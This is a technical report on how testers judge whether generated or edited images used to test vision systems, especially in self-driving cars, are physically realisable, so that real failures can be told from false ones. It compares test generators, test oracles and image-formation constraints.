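# Physical realism of synthetic test images: telling real failures of vision systems from false ones

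## How vision systems are tested with generated images

A vision system turns camera images into output that a machine can act on, such as the name of an object, the edges of a lane or a steering angle. Most of these systems are now neural networks, which learn their behaviour from labelled examples. Nobody can work out from the code alone what a network will do with a new image, so developers have to test it. They usually set aside some of the labelled photographs, train the network on the rest, and count how often it gets the set-aside ones right.

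Since about 2017, software researchers have also tested vision systems with computer-generated images and with camera images altered by a program. A test input generator is a program that makes such images, usually by searching for ones on which the system under test fails. The system under test is the trained model, or the vehicle or robot containing it. Much of this work concerns self-driving cars, but researchers have applied the same methods to programs that read handwritten digits or estimate where a person is looking.

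A vision system's failure on a generated image counts for less than a failure on a photograph, because the photograph shows a real scene captured by a real camera. A failure on a generated image is poor evidence against the system if its camera could never have produced that image, or if the tester expected the wrong answer for it.

### Why recorded photographs are not enough

Much of the early research used a dataset from Udacity, an online-education company that ran a public self-driving challenge. Its test portion holds 5,614 frames from a dashboard camera running at 20 frames per second, or less than five minutes of driving. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reports that those frames show only sunny weather, so even a perfect score on them would not show how a model steers in rain.

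*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro and Showgan, 2025) describes the "prohibitive cost" of photographing the missing weather and annotating the images. Annotation is included because a photograph is of little use for testing until a person has marked what is in it. The cost also grows with every condition on the list, such as snow, snow at night, and snow at night on a bend. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) gave this growth as a reason for generating test images automatically.

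Dangerous scenes are even harder to photograph, because it would be unacceptable to send a pedestrian in front of a moving car to get a picture. Recordings of ordinary drives rarely include accidents. Tian and colleagues include in their list of accidents a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla's camera failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Few test sets would have included that combination before the crash.

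How much of this matters for a given car depends on its operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) in which the system is meant to work. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, cite a safety standard and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that both require extensive coverage of those conditions. A manufacturer needs test evidence from snowy conditions if its domain includes snow, but learns much less from a failure on a snowy image if the domain excludes it.

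Driving simulators, which are built on video-game engines, supply some of the missing scenes, but only under conditions that someone has programmed. It is difficult to produce artificial data that a car's sensors respond to as they do to the world. Foretellix, a firm that develops software for verifying self-driving cars, called this the "synthetic sensor input" problem in a January 2017 post on its company blog, which is a practitioner's account and not a peer-reviewed study.

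### Where the correct answer comes from

An image is only one part of a test. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides any software test into an input, the program under test, the program's output, and an oracle that decides whether the output is correct. In the paper's example, a function that checks whether a year is a leap year returns "false" for 1900. A tester can tell that this is correct only because the rule about century years is available from a source outside the program. The oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer. For most real programs, nobody has the correct answers ready, and finding them by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

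Correct behaviour is especially hard to specify for driving. Tian and colleagues point out that a complete specification would have to reproduce a human driver's judgement, and *AutoMT* (2025) adds that traffic is too complex for anyone to list all the expected outcomes. For recorded frames, the human driver's steering angle is a practical substitute, and the Udacity data include it for each frame. Generated images have no recorded angle of their own. In one experiment Tian and colleagues made 70,000 images from 1,000, and labelling them afresh would have brought back the expense that the generator was supposed to remove.

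Testers usually start from an image whose label is already known, called the seed image, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. The generator changes the seed slightly, and the tester assumes that the label still holds.

The idea is a form of metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks how two outputs relate without knowing what either should be. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.73 can still require that the program's answer for −0.73 be the same number with the sign reversed. The corresponding requirement for driving is that the steering angle stay the same when only the weather in the picture changes.

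Taken literally the requirement is too strict, since a car can travel safely at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues therefore allow a margin. Write $\hat\theta_i$ for the human driver's angle on seed image $i$, and $\theta_{ti}$ for the model's angle on the altered version. The model passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{orig}$$

where $MSE_{orig}$ is the model's average squared error on the untouched photographs and $\lambda$ is a number that the tester picks. Suppose the root of that average is 2 degrees. Then $\lambda = 1$ allows an error of 2 degrees on the altered images, and $\lambda = 9$ allows 6. A small $\lambda$ flags harmless wobbles, a large one lets real errors through, and nothing in the method says where to stop.

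In *DeepRoad*, Zhang and colleagues count the frames on which the model's steering angle for the altered image differs from its own angle for the seed by more than a set bound. They don't compare either angle with the human driver's, so a model that makes the same steering error on the seed and in the snow passes this check. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend any oracle's verdict. For *DeepTest*, one would cite a human's steering on a dry day and the belief that the alteration changed nothing relevant to steering. *DeepRoad* relies on the same belief, along with the model's output for the seed.

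The correct output for an altered image is not always the same as for the original. Tian and colleagues note that rotating a photograph by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle a great deal, depending on what the picture contains. They therefore reported failures only for kinds of alteration under which the model's average error stayed close to its error on the originals. This removes bad tests, but it would also remove any condition that makes the model fail on nearly every frame, because such a condition raises the average error too. Testers would particularly want to know about that kind of condition. Riccio and Tonella later asked human assessors to check images from several generators and found that the images did not always keep the label of the seed image. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes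 the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a test, as a major bottleneck.

### A clear road edited to show snow

A test might start with a clear-day photograph from a car's front camera, showing a two-lane road with painted markings and a pedestrian near the kerb. The system under test locates the lane correctly and detects the pedestrian. An image generator then produces a version of the photograph with snow on the road, verges and roofs. On this version, the system places the lane boundary half a metre too far to the left or fails to report the pedestrian.

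Zhang and colleagues trained an image-translation network on clear Udacity frames and snowy driving videos from YouTube, then used it to convert the Udacity drives to snow. They fed each original frame and its snowy version to three steering models, and reported thousands of inconsistencies from their snowy and rainy images combined. They built the tool because they distrusted the fog and rain in *DeepTest*. In their view, those images looked so artificial that a wrong steering angle could have come from either a flaw in the model or an inadequate test. They support the claim that their own snow is better largely by printing real YouTube frames and generated ones for readers to compare.

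A failure on the edited photograph could have several causes. The generator may have moved the edge of the road while whitening it, which would make the old lane label wrong, or it may have smeared the pedestrian into a snowbank. The label may still be correct, but the snow may have a texture that no lens and sensor would record. The image is then not physically realisable, meaning that no possible scene could have produced it through that camera. Or the snow may be realistic, and the system may perform poorly in snow.

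Whether a label stays correct after an edit also depends on the task. If an edit adds snow but does not move the road, testers can fairly expect the system to steer at the same angle, but not to drive at the same speed, since a careful driver slows down on snow.

### Single images and closed loops

The tests described so far use one image at a time. The model receives an image and gives an answer, and the tester compares the answer with the label. Software-testing researchers call this offline testing, and people who work on driving models call it open-loop testing. In closed-loop (or online) testing, the model's answer steers the car, and the next image shows the road from the car's new position.

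*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists three places to test a driving system: a simulator, a closed track and the public road. Most closed-loop testing uses simulators because they are safer and cheaper. It is also easier to judge whether the system failed in a simulator, which records exactly where the lane is. The tester can check whether the car left the lane without needing a correct steering angle for each frame.

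Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often offline and online tests agree. They ran three steering models through 90 simulated scenarios and scored each run both ways. A run passed the offline test if the average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The results disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, depending on the model. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the steering error was acceptable but the car strayed too far from the centre. In one run, the error stayed below 1 degree on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre because small errors in the same direction add up.

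The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, but they report that their conclusion also holds with a stricter offline threshold. A survey of driving models, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), gives a more general reason to expect such results: an open-loop test presents only situations that an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test presents the ones that the model gets itself into. Ul Haq and colleagues also found that large errors offline nearly always went with a lane departure online, but they averaged those errors over a whole drive. These findings don't show how much a single misread snow frame matters, because one bad frame between good ones may have no effect on where the car goes.

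Closed-loop scores also have defects. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator. On its ten-route development set, they tested a dummy driver that ignores the cameras, holds a constant speed and steers toward the next point on the route. It scored 48.57, against 53.42 and 52.37 for two much-cited models, UniAD and VAD. The scores were close partly because the benchmark's controller often replaced a model's steering with an angle toward the route point. When they switched this off, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and VAD's hardly changed, so a score like UniAD's original one could hide a vision failure.

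Generated images can also be used in closed-loop tests. Baresi and colleagues intercept each camera image from a simulator, redraw it in another season or weather, and pass it to the driving system, whose commands then move the car in the original simulation. With 108 such simulations, they provoked 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions had produced. The method changes only how the scene looks. They state that they do not model changes in friction, so the car grips a snowy road as well as a dry one.

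### What a pass or a failure can mean

In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) distinguish whether a test passes or fails from the possible causes of that result. Applying this distinction to generated images gives four verdicts.

| Verdict | What has happened | With the snow image |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | The test reports a failure and the system is at fault | The snow is as a camera would record it, the pedestrian is plainly there, and the system misses her |
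| False failure | The test reports a failure, but the cause is a defect in the image or in the assumed answer | The edit dissolved the pedestrian into a snowbank, and the system "misses" her |
| Correct pass | The test reports a pass, and the system does handle the condition | The system finds the lane in the image and would find it in real snow |
| Missed failure | The system has a real defect that testing does not bring to light | The edit left the lane markings bare, and the system followed them; under real snow it would have lost the lane |

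Bare road markings in a snowy scene are a realistic worry, because one of the editing methods that Baresi and colleagues tried keeps the road's pixels unchanged and repaints only the surroundings. This protects the label very well, but it leaves a clean road running through the snow.

A missed failure can also occur when a snow image exposes a real weakness but someone decides the image looks fake and discards the result. A false failure, meanwhile, doesn't show that the system works. A car that "missed" a pedestrian whom the editor had erased may still perform badly in real snow, but the test provides no evidence that it does.

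Ul Haq and colleagues found what were probably false failures while checking their simulator. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real Udacity video that had similar steering, and compared each model's error on the two. For two models, the errors were within 2.5 degrees of each other in more than 95% of pairs. For the third, Chauffeur, this was true of only 66.3% of pairs, and in all the others the error was larger on the simulated images. The researchers tentatively suggest that Chauffeur was fitted too closely to the texture of real photographs.

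## What it means for a generated image to be physically realisable

A camera image depends on the scene in front of the lens, on the state of the camera and on random disturbance in its electronics. In symbols,

$$x = s(w, c, n)$$

where $x$ is the image, $w$ is the scene (including its light), $c$ is the condition of the sensor (its lens, its exposure setting, any dirt or damage), $n$ is the noise, and $s$ is the process that turns all of these into pixel values. An image is physically realisable for a given camera if some possible $w$, $c$ and $n$ would produce it. The snowy photograph of the previous section meets this definition if snow could have lain on that road in such a way that the car's own camera recorded those pixels. The snowfall need never have happened.

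Taken literally, the definition covers nearly every image, because a camera pointed at a good screen can record almost any picture. Even a cartoon pedestrian is realisable as a photograph of a cartoon. A tester needs the narrower condition that the scene the test claims to show could have produced the image. If the label is "pedestrian at 20 metres", then $w$ has to contain a person at 20 metres and not a poster of one. Random noise could also in principle add up to any pattern, so "possible" has to mean noise that the sensor has some appreciable chance of producing.

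### Why a tester cannot choose the pixels freely

A program can write any numbers into an image file, but a camera is a physical sensor, and physical laws limit what such sensors can output (*Perception of the Environment*, 2022).

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) demonstrates one way to respect that limit. It changes the lighting of a computed scene, or the shapes of its objects, instead of changing pixel values directly, which is the usual way to fool an image classifier. A renderer, a program that calculates a picture from a description of a scene, then produces the pixels. The renderer also calculates how each pixel's colour responds to a small change in light or shape, and the method uses this information to search for a picture that the classifier gets wrong. In the formula, the search changes $w$, and $x$ changes as a result. When the largest change to any pixel is the same, the resulting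 images look more natural than directly altered ones. They are realisable only to the extent that the renderer matches the real camera.

A moving vehicle adds a further constraint, which Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, set out formally. Falsification is the search for a run of a system that breaks a stated requirement, such as "never hit an obstacle". They describe the system with three equations:

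$$\dot{\xi} = f(\xi, u, env), \qquad u = g(z), \qquad z = h(\xi, env)$$

Here $\xi$ is the state of the car (position, heading, steering angle, speed), $env$ is everything outside the car, $z$ is the sensor reading and $u$ is the command to the wheels. The last equation is the image-formation formula again, with the car's state separated from the rest of the scene and the noise left out for simplicity. The other two equations complete the closed loop. The controller $g$ turns a reading into a command, and $f$ gives the resulting change in the car's state.

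Most falsification tools treat the input as a signal the tester can choose freely. Elimelech and colleagues accept this for single numbers that fluctuate on their own, like wind direction or a patient's blood glucose, but not for the output of a camera or laser scanner. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead. After one second she should be 15 metres away if the car kept its speed, or 18 metres away if it braked at 6 metres per second squared. A film prepared in advance would show her at 15 metres even if the car had braked.

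Whether a sequence of images is realisable depends on the system under test as well as on the camera. Every frame of a recorded drive is realisable because a camera took it, but the sequence is realisable only for a system that steers the way the recorded driver did.

Elimelech and colleagues let the tester choose only the environment and the car's starting state, and the simulator produces the sensor readings during the run. They call a simulated run "valid" if its trajectory and readings are both consistent with the models of sensor, controller and motion. Changing the obstacles and simulating again always produces a valid run. However, the readings are only guaranteed to be consistent with $h$, the simulator's sensor model. If $h$ models the camera poorly, every run can be valid even though no real camera would record the simulated images.

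### Where an image can depart from physics

The most obvious departures from physical realism are in the scene itself, where objects may lack support or be the wrong size. For example, if a level camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall standing 20 metres away should appear $1000 \times 1.7 / 20 = 85$ pixels high, with her feet 75 pixels below the horizon. If an editor pastes in a figure 170 pixels high with its feet on that same spot, the picture shows either a person 3.4 metres tall or an ordinary person 10 metres away, floating 75 centimetres above the road. *MultiTest* (2024), a method for inserting objects into driving data, enforces physical constraints on each insertion for this reason, and questions whether errors found without them help anyone understand the system's risks.

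The image must also be consistent with how light travels. Shadows must match the position of the sun, near objects must hide those behind them, and parallel road edges must converge in perspective. Wet asphalt must reflect what stands on it. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple editing software does not reproduce these reflections. Similar rules apply to LiDAR, which measures distances by timing laser pulses, because a beam that hits a solid surface does not reach anything behind it. *FuzzSense* (2025), a tool that adds points to LiDAR recordings, therefore never places one added point in the shadow of another.

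An image can show a possible scene but not as the sensor would record it. The lens distorts straight lines in a particular way, the exposure setting determines which highlights burn out, and noise should affect a pasted pedestrian as it affects the road around her. A LiDAR sends out its beams at fixed angles. With a vertical spacing of 0.4 degrees, about twelve beams hit a person at 20 metres and about six at 40, so a generator that adds a pedestrian fifty rows tall at either distance has produced data that the device could not have measured.

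The frames in a sequence also have to be consistent with each other. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, generate each image separately, and Baresi and colleagues warn that consecutive frames may differ drastically. A snowbank, for example, could change shape many times a second. The models also take seconds to generate each image. The researchers used the diffusion model's pictures to train a faster network, which then redrew the simulator's frames more consistently.

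Finally, all of a vehicle's sensors should record the same scene. According to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing test scenes, the rain and puddle settings in the CARLA simulator affect only the colour camera. In a simulated downpour, the camera therefore records rain while the LiDAR measures clear air. A system that fuses the two may fail just because their data conflict, so *MultiTest* generates matching camera and LiDAR data together.

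### Cracked glass in front of the camera

The definition of a realisable image includes images from faulty sensors, which can look very odd. In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari studied one such fault, broken glass in front of the camera. Indoors, they photographed a stationary vehicle through broken tempered glass. Outdoors, they placed a camera beside a coin-sized crack in a windscreen, filmed traffic, and ran a standard object detector on the video. The detector missed vehicles in some frames and reported nonexistent ones in others. In one frame its confidence in a real car rose from 0.75 to 0.92, apparently because the crack gave the car a sharper edge.

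One program simulates broken glass because its developers could not find enough photographs of it to build a dataset. The program scatters 10,000 particles over a plane, joins them into a mesh of triangles, and applies a force at a random point. Stress spreads along the edges of the mesh, and the glass cracks wherever the stress exceeds the strength of the material. The program then links the stressed points into a crack pattern, a renderer calculates the light that the cracks reflect, and a blur accounts for the glass being too close to the lens to be in focus. The whole process takes about 1.6 seconds per pattern.

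To test the result, they laid simulated cracks over ordinary photographs, and did the same with crack patterns from real photographs found online. They then measured average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, for objects lying behind the cracks. These are some of the scores at the more lenient of their two matching thresholds:

| Photographs and detector | Object | No crack | Real crack pattern | Simulated crack pattern |
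|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Truck | 12.39 | 3.59 | 3.76 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Car | 58.99 | 50.7 | 57.73 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.64 | 69.72 | 17.84 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.47 | 54.33 | 25.95 |

For trucks, the simulated cracks had the same effect on the score as the real patterns. For KITTI pedestrians, the score fell under the simulated cracks but nearly tripled under the real patterns. Prabhakar and colleagues connect this rise with the extra edge seen in their outdoor video, but it is hard to see how edges could nearly triple the score, and the real-pattern results are based on only 65 photographs, multiplied by shifting, flipping and cropping. On BDD100K, the simulated cracks lowered the detector's score by about forty points and the real patterns lowered it by twelve.

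Both columns come from overlays, not from images taken through broken glass. The rendering equations describe light reflected from the cracks, but not how light from the scene bends as it passes through them. The physical model of how glass breaks therefore makes the crack pattern plausible, but it doesn't establish that a camera behind such glass would record these pixels.

By one statistical measure, the simulated crack patterns were close to real ones, yet they affected pedestrian detection differently. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It was 0.36 between simulated and real crack patterns, compared with 2.434 between street scenes and pictures of cats.

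### Five properties that testers confuse

Whether an image is physically realisable depends on physics and the camera. Testers also ask whether it is valid for a given task. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". An ordinary photograph of a car is therefore an invalid input for a program that names animals. The program still returns the name of some animal, whereas a square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number. Riccio and Tonella add in a footnote that realism is different from validity, since a digitally altered dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

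Ruck and colleagues define realism for weather edits as the degree to which an edited image is "perceptually and statistically indistinguishable" from a genuine one taken in the condition it depicts. Their definition covers both how convincing the weather looks and whether the rest of the scene is unchanged. Whether an image is realistic depends on the observer or measure, and observers make mistakes. For example, the vision-language models that Ruck and colleagues used as judges (models that take images and text and answer in text) rejected some genuine photographs of bad weather.

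Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish realism from fidelity. Fidelity is how accurately a model represents selected properties of the thing it models, while realism is a broader resemblance to real observations, scenes or behaviour. A camera model that reproduces a lens's distortion to the pixel can therefore have high fidelity for that property even if it leaves out raindrops on the glass.

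Two further properties concern frequency. An image is in-distribution if it is statistically similar to the system's training data. A real photograph of fog is out of distribution for a model trained on sunny drives. An image is likely within the operational design domain if the conditions it shows are common where the system is meant to work. The training data and the domain can differ considerably, as when a manufacturer promises that a system will work in fog after collecting almost no images of fog.

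Papers use "valid" in different senses, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. Some use it as Riccio and Tonella do, and another uses it for consistency in the sense of Elimelech and colleagues. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls a failure "valid" if it recurs in all three of the simulators used, on the assumption that it then reflects a true defect. The simulators could share a flaw, so recurrence doesn't prove this. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) applies the word to the look of the whole image. One of its examples is a portrait edited to close the eyes. The edit makes only the requested change, but a sharp transition around the eyes makes it visible. In this report's terms, that portrait is valid but unrealistic.

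### Hard cases

| Image | Realisable | Realistic | Valid | In-distribution | Likely in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon dog, for a classifier trained on animal photographs | Not as a live dog | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| House number edited from 3 to 8, for a digit reader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Road seen through a cracked lens | Yes | Often not | Yes, while the road is legible | No | Rarely |
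| Photograph with invisible pixel noise | Almost never | Yes, to people | Yes | Depends on the measure | No |
| White truck against a bright sky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Rarely |
| Snowy road driven with dry-road grip | Single frames perhaps, the run no | Single frames perhaps | Yes | Depends on the training data | No |

The house number has all five properties and can still cause a false failure. If the tester keeps the old label, 3, a system that correctly reads 8 will be marked wrong. Checking label preservation requires comparing the image with the expected answer, so inspecting the image alone is not enough.

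Invisible pixel noise is harder to classify, because each change may be no larger than the camera's own noise, yet the whole pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance. If the failure depends on 100 pixels each being slightly too bright or too dark in a particular arrangement, and the camera's noise pushes each pixel either way with equal chance, the arrangement comes up about once in $10^{30}$ frames. Riccio and Tonella say that such corruptions are difficult to observe in the world unless the camera malfunctions, and consider them more relevant to security testing. An attacker who can alter the data between camera and network can add the pattern directly.

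In the last row, the fault is in the simulated physics rather than the image. *1st. World and client*, a page of CARLA's documentation, states that weather changes are only visual and do not affect physics. The stopping distance of a car on a level road is roughly $v^2 / (2 \mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car stops in 12 metres on dry asphalt, with a coefficient of about 0.8, and in 49 metres on packed snow, with a coefficient of 0.2. If the car brakes at that speed for a pedestrian 30 metres away on a simulated snowy road that still has dry-road friction, it will stop in time, but on real snow it would hit her.

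*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that sets tyre friction from the depth of water and the type of road surface. It reports that driving programs trained with realistic vehicle dynamics succeeded 99.5% of the time when moved to a simplified motion model, but programs trained on the simplified model succeeded only 47.3% of the time when moved to the realistic one. Both tests were done entirely in simulation. The simulator's "hard rain" is also somewhat doubtful, because its friction coefficient is about 0.001, far slipperier than ice. The value is that low because the tyre model predicts that the car is almost floating on the water.

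### Which property supports which claim

To show that a classifier misnames something a person can name, a tester needs only a valid image and a correct label. A misnamed cartoon dog is fair evidence of that, but it doesn't show that the classifier will misname a live dog.

To show that a system can fail in the field, a tester needs a physically realisable image and the correct answer for it. The image does not have to look realistic. A view through cracked glass may look fake to every observer, but a failure on it is real if the glass can crack that way. The image does not have to be likely either, though a manufacturer deciding what to repair first will want to know how often the condition arises.

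An estimate of how often the system fails in snow requires realisable test images that also occur in about the same proportions as in the domain. A thousand realisable images of the same rare drift would give a badly wrong rate. Each image must also show the condition it is labelled with, and using real water does not guarantee this. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that at two physical rain-test sites the measured rainfall clearly deviated from the set value, and that the rain could fall unevenly across the test area. Photographs taken there are realisable, but a failure rate recorded for one rainfall intensity may belong to another.

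To show that the developers' training failed, rather than their choice of training data, an image should be in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training data. Failing on a sunny road like those in the training data is a different fault from failing in fog when the training data contained none.

Passing a test on snowy images supports the claim that a system handles snow only if the images reproduce what makes snow hard, such as hidden markings, low contrast and flakes on the lens. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a simulator more benign than reality as a source of false confidence, and argue that evidence has to be judged against the specific claim being tested. If the claim is that a whole vehicle will stop in time, the evidence can be worthless even when every image is faultless, unless the simulated tyres slip as they would on the road shown.

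## How each way of generating images departs from reality

A simulator produces an image from a description of a scene. Most other generators start from a photograph, or from a neural network trained on photographs, and produce new pixels without describing a scene, so nothing guarantees that any scene matches the result. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, call an image conforming if some arrangement of the real world could have produced it, which is nearly the definition of physically realisable. How an image fails to conform depends largely on what the generator changes and what it ignores.

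### Patches, brightness and noise

The early tools changed pixels directly. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) starts with a photograph and several networks trained for the same job. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect each network's output, then alters the photograph step by step until one network disagrees with the others. At least one of them must then be wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The search also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive, because they may cause errors those tests missed. On a laptop it found about one failure per second. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a road photograph but turned right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

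DeepXplore changes images only with a few effects meant to resemble real ones. Riccio and Tonella list these as a small patch of random pixels, a uniform change in brightness, and altered squares at random positions. The patch represents something blocking the view, but it has hard edges and unrelated colours inside, whereas dirt on a lens is out of focus and fades at the edges.

The brightness effect shifts every pixel value by the same amount, whereas real dimming reduces all the light in proportion. Suppose a bright wall has the value 200 and a pedestrian's dark coat has the value 40. Ignoring the camera's tone adjustments, halving the light would give 100 and 20. Subtracting 100 from both gives 100 and 0, so the coat loses all its detail. A slight darkening, like the one in the guardrail example, is much closer to what a camera would record.

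A later tool, DLFuzz, adds faint noise chosen to make an error more likely to the photograph. The scene usually stays recognisable, but Riccio and Tonella found that only half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images kept their label. A camera would also almost never produce such invisible noise by chance.

Riccio and Tonella also point out that pixel-changing tools stay close to the photographs they start from. Searching more widely by changing pixels is hopeless, even for tiny images. A picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so about $10^{1888}$ different images are possible, and almost all of them look like static.

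### Searching the latent space of a generative model

A generative network trained on digits can turn a list of, say, 100 numbers into a picture of a digit. The set of all these lists is the network's latent space. Similar lists usually give similar pictures, so changing a few numbers may slant a digit or thicken its strokes instead of scattering specks over it.

Two kinds of network dominated the early work. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has one part that compresses an image into a list of numbers and another that rebuilds the image from that list. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that makes images and a second network that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both.

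SINVAD, one of the tools Riccio and Tonella describe, adds a random value to one number in the list and turns the result back into an image. It keeps changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer or cause unusual activity inside the classifier. A related tool, Feature Perturbations, instead changes the output of the generator's first layers, which represent broad features of the image.

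These methods produce images very different from any photograph in the dataset, and the images are often convincing. But the network has learned which pixels tend to occur together, not how a camera forms an image. With digits, the label often becomes wrong. Nothing in the list of numbers marks where a 5 becomes a 6, so a search for images that the classifier no longer calls 5 can easily pass that point and produce a real 6. With larger photographs, the object itself may lose its overall structure. Riccio and Tonella describe one SINVAD image as an incoherent patch of unrelated elements, even though its small-scale features came from the training data.

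### Moving the outline of a digit

DeepJanus avoids both pixels and latent spaces. It converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, moves the points that define its lines, and converts the drawing back into pixels. *XMutant* (2025), which uses a similar representation, describes the lines as cubic Bézier curves. Each curve has two end points, $P_0$ and $P_3$, and two control points, $P_1$ and $P_2$, that pull it sideways:

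$$B(t) = (1-t)^3 P_0 + 3(1-t)^2 t\, P_1 + 3(1-t)t^2 P_2 + t^3 P_3$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $B(t)$ travels along the stroke. At the middle, where $t = 0.5$, the weight of $P_1$ is 3/8, so moving that control point by 4 pixels moves the middle of the stroke by 1.5 pixels. This changes only the shape of the stroke and leaves the background black, but a large enough move can close the gap in a 5 and make it a 6.

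The test image loses any detail that the drawing leaves out. Riccio and Tonella applied the same method to colour photographs of house numbers and got black-and-white pictures that kept little more than the digits' contours. They found no suitable drawing model for the varied photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

DeepJanus has also tested driving systems. *XMutant* represents a road by points along its centreline, so moving a point makes a new bend. A simulator then draws the scene, and any lack of realism in the camera image comes from the simulator.

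### Pasting real cars into real streets

Woodlief and colleagues reasoned that pixels from real photographs would be more likely to conform to reality than invented ones. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Labelling one image can take more than 90 minutes. Their program copies a car or pedestrian from one photograph, pastes it into another, and makes the same change to the labels, which gives the correct answer for the new image with almost no extra work. It can also repaint a car already in the photograph.

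The program pastes each object at the pixel position it had in its source photograph. It first checks that the object was not partly hidden and that the lower left corner of the box around it would rest on road. The object's median brightness must also be within 5 units, or about 2%, of the brightness of the area it will cover. The vanishing points of the two photographs, where parallel road edges appear to meet, must lie in the same quarter of the image.

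The last check allows large errors. With the camera from the earlier example, 1.5 metres above a flat road, a car whose tyres appear 75 pixels below the horizon is 20 metres away. If the car is pasted at the same position in a photograph whose horizon is 75 pixels higher, its tyres are 150 pixels below the horizon, which puts it 10 metres away. It should look twice as large, but the program doesn't resize it. Woodlief and colleagues show a pasted car with this kind of fault, far too small for its surroundings.

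Pasted cars may also not match the lighting of the scene. A car with a bright reflection can end up on a cloudy street, and no pasted car casts a shadow because the dataset doesn't record where the light comes from. Placement can be wrong too, and one car was pasted over a person walking a dog. Forbidding all overlap would have prevented this, but also ruled out ordinary scenes in which a nearby car hides part of something behind it. Repainting a car is safer, though it can turn the brake lights blue.

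The researchers made 150,000 images, 50,000 for each kind of edit, and tested five systems that label every pixel of a street scene. They counted an inconsistency whenever a system's score fell by at least one percentage point after the edit, and found 1,210 inconsistencies from 884 images. They inspected every image with a fall of 5 points or more and a tenth of the images with smaller falls. If any of the three researchers thought an image did not conform, they recorded a false failure.

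The judges rejected between 11% and 43% of the inspected images with falls of 1 to 5 points, depending on the system. For falls of 5 to 10 points, they rejected 47% to 75% for four of the systems and none for the fifth. These shares are higher than they would otherwise be because one objection was enough to reject an image. On the other hand, the judges were assessing their own tool, and a few seconds per image is not long enough to check a shadow or a distance carefully.

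Removing an object proved harder than adding one. Woodlief and colleagues built a prototype that erased a car by inpainting, or filling the gap with plausible pixels. This left distortions and odd lighting where the car had been. The correct annotation for the filled area was also unknown, since nobody had recorded what was behind the car.

### Weather added by formula

Weather filters apply a fixed rule to the whole photograph and leave its contents in place, so the label seems likely to stay correct. Woodlief and colleagues consider added fog much more likely to conform than a box drawn over part of the scene. Whether the fog conforms depends on whether the filter takes distance into account.

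Fog removes some of an object's light on the way to the camera and adds grey light of its own. The standard model is

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $I$ is the pixel in fog, $J$ is the same pixel in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the fog's density. With $\beta$ at 0.03 per metre, 55% of the light from a car 20 metres away survives, but only 17% from a car 60 metres away. A filter that mixes the same amount of grey into every pixel leaves the distant car as clear as the near one. A detector could pass that test and still miss the distant car in real fog.

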